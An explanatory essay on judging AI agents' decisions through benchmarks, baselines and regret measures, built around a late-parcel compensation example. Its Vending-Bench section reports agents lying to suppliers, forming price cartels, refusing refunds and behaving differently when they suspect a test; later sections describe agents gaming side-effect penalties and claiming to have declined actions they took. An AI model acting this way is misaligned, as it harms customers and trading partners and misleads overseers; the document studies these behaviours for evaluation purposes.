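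A payment of this kind is a market price for the job, not for the result. It depends on how hard the work is and how many people are willing to do it, and the client may raise it if nobody has offered an acceptable solution. The result must have been worth at least the payment to the client, who would otherwise not have paid, but it could have been worth a hundred times more.

The price of the job is an even poorer measure of the choices made within it. A programmer fixing a $50 bug may decide whether to write customers' passwords to a log file, and writing them there could cost the company millions. A $32,000 feature may consist mostly of routine steps that any competent programmer would take. Calculating expected gain requires the difference between a choice and its baseline, which invoices don't list.

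In SWE-Lancer's management tasks, the agent reads several freelancers' proposals for a job and picks one. It earns the job's full price if it picks the one the real manager picked, but that price can differ from the value of the choice. Suppose the job pays $1,000, and the manager's pick and another proposal would fix the bug equally well. Choosing between them is worth nothing, but the benchmark pays $1,000 for the manager's pick and nothing for the other. If the other proposal would bring down the company's payment system, the right choice is worth far more than $1,000, but the benchmark still pays $1,000.

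Later benchmarks compare finished work. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or an engineering plan. Experts in each occupation judge whether a model's work or a human professional's is better, without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

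GDPval measures quality against a professional standard, which comes much closer to judging the work than a payment does. But it counts a slightly neater slide deck and a contract that avoids a ruinous clause as one win each. The experts also take the assignment as given, so they can prefer the model's marketing plan to the human's without judging whether the company should launch the product.

The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether an agent can deliver what a client ordered. It uses 240 whole freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation and game design. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the human freelancer's. The best agent at launch met this standard on 2.5% of projects, but that figure is more than a year old, and today's agents are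 several generations newer.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* ranks agents by actual profit, but so far this mainly rewards them for spending little. The company, which tests agents by letting them run businesses, has models invent a business and try to make money in the real world. In early December 2026, the 15 businesses on display had made 12 sales between them and were all losing money. The smallest loss, $18, belonged to a business that had sold nothing, while one that sells last-minute funeral programmes had made two sales and lost $503. Some of these businesses may well become profitable, since most businesses spend money before they make any.

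### What a bank balance leaves out

Andon Labs' best-known test, *Vending-Bench 2*, is a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The agent finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other.

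The instructions tell the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. This makes V clear, but it also makes many things worthless, including stock left in the machine on the last day and the goodwill of a customer who would have come back the next morning.

The balance doesn't even include the fees for running the model. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average and GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. A year of Astra's decisions cost $810 in fees to OpenAI, compared with $104 for Sol, and subtracting these fees reduces Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381. A high balance is also not necessarily a good result, since Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

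Andon Labs also read the agents' emails, notes and reasoning. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had access to the true figure when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. This rule is sensible because models often misremember prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds figures on truces and refunds from Opus 5's Arena games.

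| Model | Average balance, playing alone | Conduct, alone and in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games, broke 11 truces, paid $8.54 in refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, made hiding duplicate shipments a policy, refused most refunds |
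| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Some of this misconduct raises the balance. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. The savings counted toward the model's score just as if it had found a cheaper wholesaler. Claude World, a fan site, quotes an end-of-year review in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies because it had saved hundreds of dollars.

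One model's results seem to show that honesty costs money. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs found no cases of Claude Opus 4.8 deceiving anyone or trying to gain power over rivals, both of which its predecessors had done. It still joined price cartels, but less often, and it made much less money than the previous Opus and Sonnet models.

Most of the reasons Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 had nothing to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its vending machine nearly empty. In the Arena, it priced Coke far above its competitors and kept the price there when sales stopped, which it justified as "premium positioning". It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. Andon Labs suspects that the model reasoned so much that it kept running out of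 room and had to compress its memory. With less reasoning it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

Weak bargaining may be an exception. Opus 4.8 accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and an agent that won't invent rival quotes gives up a useful tactic. But GPT-6 Astra never lied and made more money than any other agent, so an agent can be honest and still bargain well.

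Similarly, Opus 5.5's refusal to join cartels does not explain why it earned $1,947 less than Opus 5, because those balances come from runs in which each model played alone and had nobody to collude with. The difference is also smaller than the $2,094 margin that the leaderboard gives for Opus 5's average, so it may be mostly chance.

Bad behaviour doesn't reliably increase earnings either. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. (With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by this much about one time in ten.) Yet Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 and finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. Since the balance doesn't show whether an agent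 behaved well or badly, an evaluator has to examine its conduct directly.

Neither half of the record necessarily predicts how a model would run a real business, because the models often realise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a refund because the customers weren't real. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the newer Fable 5.2 recalled details from the benchmark's paper and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came twelfth. A model might be more careful with real customers, or less careful when it doesn't suspect that anyone is watching.

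### Charging for the harm or forbidding it

An economist might reply that none of this is an argument against scoring agents in money. Andon Labs left some costs out of the balance, and it could include them by charging the agent for each harm. Where a charge seems inappropriate, it could set a hard limit and disqualify any agent that crosses it.

Charging works well for refunds because an evaluator can estimate the unpaid amount and subtract it from the agent's score. TechRepublic reports that across six Arena games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, and GPT-5.6 Sol still won. If Opus 5 owed its customers a similar amount, it failed to pay about $108 a game. Subtracting that would hardly affect its score, since it is only about 1% of what Opus 5 made when it played alone. Anyone who thinks that ignoring nearly every complaint is a serious fault must therefore believe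 that it does more harm than the unpaid amounts, and the evaluator must again estimate the value of something without a price.

A cartel's effect is harder to value. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Suppose the price had been $2, each bottle costs the sellers $1, and sales fall from 1,200 bottles to 1,000. The sellers' profit rises by $800, from $1,200 to $2,000. The customers who keep buying pay $1,000 more. The 200 who stop buying lose the difference between what the water was worth to them and the old $2 price, which totals about $100 if those values are evenly spread between $2 and $3. Customers therefore lose $1,100, which is $300 more than the sellers gain.

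That result depends on counting a customer's dollar the same as a seller's. If the evaluator counts a customer's dollar as 50 cents, the cartel's gain of $800 exceeds the customers' weighted loss of $550, and price-fixing looks like a good decision. The gain and loss are equal when a customer's dollar counts as about 73 cents. Even with equal weights, a net loss of $300 is small for a crime that can send people to prison in the United States. The law doesn't treat the $1,000 that moved from customers to sellers as a harmless transfer, and many people would object to the cartel even if nobody had stopped buying water.

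Charges also work differently once an agent knows about them. In a simulation, the evaluator can read every email, but a company can't check every claim its purchasing agent makes. If a lie saves $200 and the company discovers 5% of lies, the penalty has to exceed $4,000 to make lying unprofitable. An agent that merely weighs penalties will behave well where it expects to be caught.

Andon Labs' reports contain signs of this. When Opus 4.8 turned down a collusive deal, it reasoned that the deal was "risky and probably against the rules", whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had appealed to ethics and integrity. Opus 5 ignored refund requests after noting that there was no clear penalty. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depended more on how easily someone could detect the behaviour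 than on how much harm it would do. The agents may behave this way partly because their instructions state that only the balance counts.

Hard limits remove the need to calculate a value, and they suit cases where almost nobody would accept the trade at any realistic price. But they need careful definitions. Opus 5 noted at one point that fixing prices could violate US competition law, and later proposed that the machines divide up the products or agree on minimum prices. Opus 4.8 reasoned that tacit coordination was "a business strategy" because no rule mentioned it. A limit on "price-fixing" that doesn't cover these arrangements would disqualify only the most blatant offenders.

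Limits don't get rid of prices entirely either, because no company can guarantee that its agent will never cross one. Suppose an agent sends a million messages a year and lies in 200 of them. If the shop could prevent half of those lies for $50,000 and decides not to, it has declined to pay $500 per lie prevented. The shop would do better to admit this and discuss whether $500 is too much.

The most practical approach is to report money and conduct separately. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) does this for the company's real vending machines, assessing how well agents perform separately from how they misbehave. A buyer can then use thresholds again. Choosing between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol involves no trade-off, because Astra earned more even after its higher fees and didn't lie.

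If Astra weren't available, the choice might be between Sol and the older GPT-5.5, which quoted its suppliers honest prices and finished with $7,524. Sol made $6,904 more. The buyer only has to know whether avoiding a year of Sol's conduct is worth more than $6,904, and doesn't have to put a value on an honest email to a supplier.

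## With what should the agent's choice be compared?

A buyer choosing between Sol and GPT-5.5 can compare the two models, but a reviewer judging a single $40 credit has to choose what to compare it with. That comparison is *b* in the formula for expected gain. People often choose it without noticing, and the choice can determine whether the credit looks like a success or a mistake.

### Five baselines for one parcel

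Suppose a retained customer is worth $300 to the shop, which is in the range where the voucher is best. Making no gesture is then worth, on average, 0.70 × 300 = $210, the voucher 0.75 × 300 − 10 = $215, and the credit 0.78 × 300 − 40 = $194.

The table compares each option with five baselines, two of which need extra assumptions. We assume that the shop's existing procedure is a $60 credit that keeps 79% of customers, and that the competent person is a clerk who sends the voucher four times in five and the $40 credit otherwise.

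| Baseline | Worth | No gesture | Voucher | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | $210.00 | 0 | +5 | −16 |
| Existing procedure | $177.00 | +33 | +38 | +17 |
| Picking one of the three at random | $206.33 | +3.7 | +8.7 | −12.3 |
| Competent person | $210.80 | −0.8 | +4.2 | −16.8 |
| Best available action | $215.00 | −5 | 0 | −21 |

The three options rank in the same order in every row, because each row subtracts a single number from all of them. An agent that only has to pick the best option can therefore ignore the baseline. The baseline matters when judging whether a choice was good enough or comparing agents that handled different cases.

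Comparing the agent's choice with doing nothing shows whether it was worth acting at all. The standard is easy to meet when almost any response would help. If a customer is locked out of an account, an agent that unlocks it after an hour of pointless questions still does far better than nothing. The comparison can also be unfair. If the shop has promised compensation for every late parcel, the −16 comes from comparing the credit with doing nothing, which the agent wasn't allowed to do.

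A manager deciding whether to replace the current procedure with an agent should compare the agent with that procedure. The credit scores +17 here only because the old procedure wasted so much money. Beating a bad procedure is a decent reason to switch, but it isn't evidence of good judgment. If the shop then makes the $40 credit its new procedure, the baseline changes and the agent's score falls to zero next month, even though its choices haven't changed.

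Random rules are useful comparisons because they separate how often an agent acts from how well it chooses when to act. In *When Does a Skill Add Value?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same agents with and without "skills", which are written procedures that a user gives an agent for a type of task. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time with a skill, the skill may have added 40 percentage points or none, depending on how often the agent succeeds without it. They also built a tool that predicts beforehand whether a skill will help with a given task.

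On one programming benchmark, the model Qwen-Turbo succeeded on 43.7% of tasks without skills and 51.4% with them. When the predictor chose whether to use skills, the model succeeded on 47.4%. That is 3.7 points better than never using skills and 4.0 points worse than always using them, though the predictor also saved about half the tokens. Neither comparison shows whether it picked the right tasks, so Xu and colleagues also compared it with a rule that uses skills just as often but at random. The predictor did better in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.3 points on average. Most of this advantage came from telling groups of tasks apart, so a simple rule for each group might do nearly as well.

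A shop could test its agent the same way. If the agent gives credits to 30% of the customers who complain, the shop should compare that choice with giving credits to a random 30% of them.

Most people who ask whether an agent is any good have in mind a comparison with a competent person. That comparison is fair only if the person has the same information, time and authority. A clerk who remembers the customer from last year knows something the agent doesn't, and an agent that can spend $40 without asking has an advantage over a clerk who needs a signature. The comparison should also be with a real person. METR's maintainers turned down many human patches that their own projects had merged, so comparing an agent with an imaginary flawless programmer would hold it to a standard that real programmers don't meet.

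The last row gives regret with a minus sign. The credit's regret is 215 − 194 = 21. "Best" here means best given the information available at the time.

Regret has an advantage over counting mistakes because it takes their size into account. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 simulated collaborations in which a model decides three times whether to rely on an unreliable partner, check its work or help it. The rules and costs are fully specified, so a program can work out the best choice at each point. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the best choice 93.2% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 90.1%. But DeepSeek's average regret was about a third of Gemini's, at 1.19% of the gap between the best and worst choices compared with 3.72%.

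### Allowing for easy cases

In 1884, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps named Finley published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 2,708 were right, or 96.6%. Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that Finley would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, if he had forecast "no tornado" every time (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

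Meteorologists now deal with this by using a skill score:

skill = (A − A_ref) / (A_perfect − A_ref)

where A is the accuracy of the forecasts, A_ref that of a reference forecast, and A_perfect that of a perfect one. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone who does no better than the reference scores 0. The guide by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather researchers, describes three common references: chance, persistence (tomorrow will be like today) and climatology (the long-term average).

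The reference can reverse the verdict. Against "never a tornado", Finley's skill is

(2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752) = −0.86.

A forecaster who issued Finley's 100 tornado warnings on random occasions would have been right about 2,655.6 times. Against that reference, Finley's skill is

(2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6) ≈ 0.36.

So Finley knew something about tornadoes, although he would have made fewer errors by always predicting no tornado. An agent that approves or refuses refunds can be in the same position. If 98% of requests are legitimate, an agent that is right 96.6% of the time makes more errors than a rule that approves everything, but may still be far better than chance at spotting fraud.

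Whether the agent should replace the rule depends on how much harm the errors do. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes a forecast's *quality*, or how well it matches what happened, from its *value*, or how much it benefits the people who use it to make decisions. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value, because people would plan for dry weather without it. A model's forecast that puts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots has poor quality by most measures, but it might be very useful to a forecaster writing a public warning.

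Finley's tornado forecasts show that a less accurate set of forecasts can be more valuable. Always forecasting "never a tornado" would have been more accurate, but it has zero value because it produces no warnings. Finley issued 100 warnings, and tornadoes followed 28 of them. Suppose each warning causes disruption equivalent to a loss of C, and each correct warning prevents a loss of L. His warnings were worth issuing if 28L > 100C, or if L is more than about 3.6 times C. That seems very likely for tornadoes.

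We can also calculate a skill score for the parcel case, with expected value in place of accuracy and "no gesture" as the reference. The score is 1 for the voucher, 0 for no gesture, and (194 − 210) / (215 − 210) = −3.2 for the credit.

### Normalised regret

RegretBench turns the same calculation upside down. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, built it to test whether models handle ambiguous requests well. The model gets a question that could mean several things and can either answer or ask what the user meant. Its reward for a conversation is 1 for finding the right meaning and 0 otherwise, minus a charge for the tokens it used and penalties for things like useless questions. Then

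normalised regret = (R_ref − R) / max(R_ref − R_base, ε)

where R is the model's average reward, R_ref that of a reference planner, and R_base that of the best policy of answering immediately. The small number ε prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the model did as well as the planner, 1 means it did no better than answering at once, and anything above 1 means that it would have done better not to ask.

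If "no gesture" takes the place of answering at once, the credit's normalised regret is 21 / 5 = 4.2. This equals one minus its skill score of −3.2, because both formulas use the same baseline and best result.

Five of the models that Ta and colleagues tested show what the measure adds:

| Model | Found the right meaning | Questioning turns | Regret | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.340 | 0.563 |
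| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.337 | 0.582 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.557 | 0.972 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.00 | 0.623 | 1.016 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | 5.231 | 8.752 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning equally often, but Scout needed nearly twice as many turns, and by this measure it was hardly better than a policy of never asking. K2-V2 almost never asked, and its score is close to 1, which suggests that the scale works as intended.

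Of the top two models, GPT-4.1 has the lower regret and Gemini the lower normalised regret. The difference is tiny, but normalising gives more weight to questions where asking could only help a little, which can produce silly results. Suppose the late parcel's customer is worth $210. The voucher then beats no gesture by $0.50, and the credit is $23.70 worse than the voucher. The credit's normalised regret is $23.70 divided by $0.50, or 47.4. That is eleven times the figure for the $300 customer, although the shop loses only $2.70 more.

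Chu and Huang avoid this by dividing regret by the gap in value between the best and worst actions, which keeps every score between 0 and 1. The $40 credit for the $300 customer scores 1 because it is the worst of the three actions. But the score then depends on how bad the worst available action is. If the agent could also have sent a $500 credit that keeps 80% of customers, worth −$260, the $40 credit's score would drop from 1 to 21 / 475, or 0.04, even though sending it would be no better a decision. It therefore makes sense to report plain regret, in V's units, alongside any normalised score.

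### Best according to whom?

Calculating regret requires knowing the best action. For the parcel, $215 is the best result only among the three options we listed. If a colleague suggests a $5 voucher that keeps 74% of customers, that option is worth 0.74 × 300 − 5 = $217, and the regret for choosing the $10 voucher rises from zero to $2.

RegretBench has the same limitation on a larger scale. Its planner searches for a good strategy using the benchmark's own lists of possible meanings and useful questions, its model of how users reply, its prices and its limit on turns. Ta and colleagues say that regret measures only how far a model falls short of the planner under those rules, and that the planner isn't the best possible conversationalist.

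This can be unfair to a model in a few ways. If it thinks of a good question that isn't on the list, the benchmark records the question as unsupported and applies a penalty. The benchmark also treats every meaning as equally likely. Real users mostly mean the common thing, so a model that answers at once with the likeliest meaning may be more sensible than its score suggests. (Ta and colleagues removed questions with one overwhelmingly dominant meaning, which reduces the problem but also makes the remaining questions less typical.)

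An agent's score also depends on how heavily the benchmark penalizes tokens. K2-Think V2 scored very badly, mainly because it used so many. Its average token penalty was 4.58, while finding the right meaning adds only 1 to the reward. Without the penalty, its reward would rise from about −4.2 to about 0.3, which is still poor, but someone who doesn't mind waiting for a long-winded assistant would consider the model mediocre rather than terrible. Ta and colleagues also note that in high-stakes settings an extra confirmation may be worth more than brevity.

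A regret of zero shows that an agent matched the best strategy its evaluators could find within their description of the problem. If a good agent regularly gets negative regret, the result is useful to the evaluators because it shows that their planner was missing something.

### Which "nothing"?

Doing nothing has to be defined before it can serve as a baseline. People who tried to build it into AI systems found that it has at least three meanings, and that each one rewards different behaviour.

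They were working on side effects. A robot that has to carry a box across a room should avoid breaking the vase on the way, without anyone having to list every object it mustn't break. One solution is to subtract a penalty for changing the world:

reward for the task − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where d measures how far apart the two states are and β sets the size of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baseline states:

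- *Starting state*: the world as it was when the agent began.
- *Inaction*: the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- *Stepwise inaction*: the world as it would be now if the agent had done everything the same up to its last action, and then nothing.

All three give different results in this version of the late parcel. On Monday the parcel is a day late, and the customer has an 80% chance of staying. If nobody does anything, the chance falls to 70% by Wednesday. The agent writes on Monday to say that the shop will make it up to her. On Wednesday it sends the $10 voucher, and her chance of staying is 75%. If it had sent nothing after making that promise, the chance would have dropped to 60%.

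With a customer worth $300, the result is worth 0.75 × 300 − 10 = $215, and Wednesday's voucher scores:

| What "nothing" means | Chance of staying | Worth | Score of the voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 80% | $240 | −25 |
| Inaction from the start | 70% | $210 | +5 |
| Inaction on Wednesday only | 60% | $180 | +35 |

The −25 includes the harm from the delay, which the courier caused. The +35 includes credit for keeping a promise, but silence was so costly only because the agent had made that promise. An evaluator who uses the stepwise baseline must therefore score Monday's message as well. If silence had followed it, the message would have reduced the customer's worth from $210 to $180, so it scores −30. The two steps add up to +5, the same score the agent gets when compared with inaction from the start. A stepwise score for a single action can be very misleading if an earlier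 action by the same agent created the need for it.

In simulations by Krakovna and colleagues, the wrong baseline changed what agents did. In one simulation, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and can do so without touching the sushi. Under two of the three measures of change, an agent penalised for departures from the starting state took the dish off the belt, because eating sushi is irreversible and the agent could prevent it. (Under the third measure, the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did, so it had no effect.) A support agent judged this way would have a reason to stop customers from cancelling their own orders.

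Comparing the agent's choice with inaction from the start solves this problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates another. In a second world, a vase moves along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. With several of the penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Similarly, an office agent could rescue an order from automatic cancellation, get credit for it, and cancel the order the next day because it would have been cancelled anyway.

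The stepwise baseline led to neither kind of behaviour in these worlds, but it needs a way to include delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, so the comparison has to run forward in time from both the state after the action and the state after doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that stopping can be dangerous. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so spilling coffee all over the car gets no penalty by comparison. They suggest a more sensible default, such as following the road, but say that it's hard to define one that works for every task.

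An evaluator should write down what "doing nothing" means before calculating anything. The definition should state when the agent stops acting and what the customer, the courier and the shop's automatic systems do from then on. I would use inaction from the start to judge a whole conversation, and the stepwise version only to find which step caused the harm.

### Giving credit for restraint

When an agent is right to do nothing, there is no state change to verify, and its choice scores zero when compared with doing nothing. To reward restraint, an evaluator has to compare the choice with the action the agent was asked to take or might easily have taken. If the customer demanded the $40 credit and the agent refused, the refusal is worth $210 − $194 = $16 more than granting the credit.

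However, as the empty responses on τ-bench showed, an agent that never does anything also leaves the database unchanged. To distinguish such an agent from one that rightly holds back, *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent two versions of every task, identical except for one detail in the request, the environment or the tools. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, for example because the changed detail makes two records contradict each other.

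The agent gets a point only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts scores 0%, and so does one that always refuses. One that ignores the details and acts at random with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 25%.

The benchmark has 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments. For tasks that involve changing something, a program checks whether the agent made the critical tool call, and a language-model judge reads its final message to see whether it declined. Both have to agree. Liu and colleagues ran 17 models, and none of them got 60% of the pairs right:

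| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

GPT-4o was last with 33.0%. Being good at tasks didn't make a model good at holding back, and that finding may last longer than the scores, which are probably out of date because developers have released several generations of models since. If the two abilities were independent, the average model would get about 0.806 × 0.591 = 48% of pairs right, which is close to its actual score.

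Gemini and Opus tie on pairs although they behave very differently, so a buyer needs to know more than the combined score. Suppose that wrongly acting does *k* times as much harm as failing to do a legitimate task. If the agent should decline half of all requests, Opus is the better choice once *k* is above about 1. If it should decline only one in twenty, Gemini is better until *k* reaches about 20. Most companies are closer to one in twenty, and Opus's caution would be a nuisance at a support desk that hands out vouchers. For an agent that can make bank transfers, *k* can easily exceed 20, which makes Opus the better choice.

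Reading the tool calls caught failures that checking only the final state would miss. In one test, three models tried to send $5,000,000 from a simulated bank account. The transfers failed only because the account didn't have enough money, so the balance was the same as if the models had refused. In 2.6% of the runs where a model should have held back, it took the critical action and then told the user it had declined. More often, in 17.8% of those runs, the model held back without telling the user why. That does no damage, but a user who doesn't know that a payment never went out can't do anything about it.

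The pairs still depend on a judgment about when an agent should hold back, and here that judgment came mostly from a language model. An automated pipeline wrote the tasks and environments. Three annotators checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94–98% as well designed. That is a good result, but in the few remaining pairs, a "failure" may have been the right decision.

An agent can correctly refuse to act without having checked the facts. SafeActBench, the benchmark in *From Evidence to Action*, has 175 cases in which the agent should take no action, and the agent passes only if it first looks up the facts that show why. *From Evidence to Action* calls this "investigated non-action". For example, a refund agent that refuses without opening the order fails, even if the refund was forbidden. A program checks the record of tool calls to see whether the agent looked up the facts.

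The researchers tested five models, each with its own developer's scaffolding and with a shared one, which makes ten combinations. They also gave the models 86 cases in which someone else proposes an action and the model only has to say allow, block or defer. With the developers' own scaffolding, the results were:

| Model | Judged a proposed action correctly | Investigated, then rightly held back | Stopped before investigating enough |
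|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9% | 72.6% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5% | 65.7% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 63.4% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5% | 49.1% | 35.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7% | 34.3% | 62.9% |

GLM-5.2 tied for best at judging someone else's proposal but came last when it had to find the facts itself. For most of these models, nearly all failures came from stopping too early. Claude Opus 5 failed 36.6% of these cases, including the 34.9% in which it stopped too early.

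Some agents made the opposite mistake in cases where they were supposed to act once they had the evidence. When the researchers made one decisive record unavailable, three of the agents still acted about half the time.

I think the rule is right for most refusals, since the agent owes the customer a look at the order before saying no. But it can require unnecessary work. If a customer wants a refund for something the shop never sold, opening three more records won't change the answer. Asking a question can waste time for the same reason.

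### What is a question worth?

Consider an account manager at the shop who knows things about customers that aren't in the database. The agent can ask, but it takes up the manager's time. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, offer a way to calculate what such a hidden fact is worth. For any plan, they define its loss as the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, with a loss of 1 for a plan that can't be carried out. Then

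value of a fact = min over plans *x* of max { loss of *x* if the fact is false, loss of *x* if it is true }

An agent that hasn't asked about a fact must pick one plan without knowing which of two situations it is in. The formula uses the plan whose worse case is least bad, and the value of the fact is the loss in that case. If one plan is best in both situations, the value is zero.

Suppose the database suggests that our customer is worth $300, and the manager may know that she is about to place a large order and is really worth $1,500. These are the losses:

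| Option | Loss if she is worth $300 | Loss if she is worth $1,500 | Worse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gesture | 2.3% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Voucher | 0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Credit | 9.8% | 0% | 9.8% |

The voucher is the safest choice, so the fact is worth 1.3%. If the manager had instead said that she is worth $800, the voucher would be best in both cases and the fact would be worth nothing, even though $800 is much more than $300 and asking might seem diligent to everyone involved.

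Bad news can also be worth nothing if it doesn't change the best choice. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, an agent plans how to blend candy, and the prices of two ingredients have changed in ways that reduce the profit. The new price of glucose syrup doesn't affect the best blend, so learning it is worth zero to an agent that already knows everything else. The new price of maltose does change the best blend and is worth 0.093.

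The Ask2Decide benchmark contains 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. A simulated operator knows facts that aren't in the records and answers only questions about specific things, so an agent can't learn them by asking "Anything else I should know?" Many of the useful facts have a "twin", a fact of the same kind that doesn't affect the best plan. In a task about door-to-door rides, for example, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline affects the best plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't.

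To find out how much the models lost by not asking well, Tang and colleagues used another baseline, the same model told everything in advance. The "asking gap" is the difference in loss between the two:

| Model | Questions per task | Loss when it had to ask | Loss when told everything | Asking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.603 | 0.029 | 0.574 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.797 | 0.058 | 0.739 |
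| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.819 | 0.258 | 0.561 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.979 | 0.173 | 0.807 |

These losses are for the first plan, before the operator has reacted to it. Most come from plans that nobody could carry out. Even GPT-6.1 Sol's first plan was impossible on 58% of the tasks.

DeepSeek has the smallest asking gap, but it did worse than the others even when told everything, so its performance had less room to fall. The small gap therefore doesn't show that it is the best at asking. A weak baseline makes the agent look good here, as the wasteful $60 credit did, and the gap is informative only alongside the agent's loss when told everything.

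The three models that regularly asked questions weren't good at choosing them. They uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins that didn't matter. On the larger tasks, there was no difference between the two rates. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task on most of these and learned only 37% of the relevant facts. More questions wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the hard part was working out which facts could change the plan.

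The measure is a weak guide to what an agent should ask because it considers the worse case and ignores how likely that case is. If only one customer in a hundred is about to place a large order, asking gains the shop $15 for that customer, or 15 cents per customer on average. That isn't worth a minute of the manager's time, but the formula gives 1.3% whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in two. An evaluator who has the probabilities should use expected values instead, as with the shop's order history.

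Chu and Huang did this for checks on a partner's work and found that most models bought too many. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046 on average, yet six of the seven models paid for it. In 17 other scenarios, no available test could have reduced later losses. Gemini 3.8 Flash bought one anyway in 12 of them, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 15.

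## How can the result of the action not taken be estimated?

The calculations for the late parcel assumed that the shop knew the retention rates, which were 70%, 75% and 78%. A real shop would have to estimate them, and its records are a poor guide because they show only whether each customer stayed after the one gesture they received. If this customer got the $40 credit and stayed, the shop can't find out whether she would also have stayed if she had received the voucher instead.

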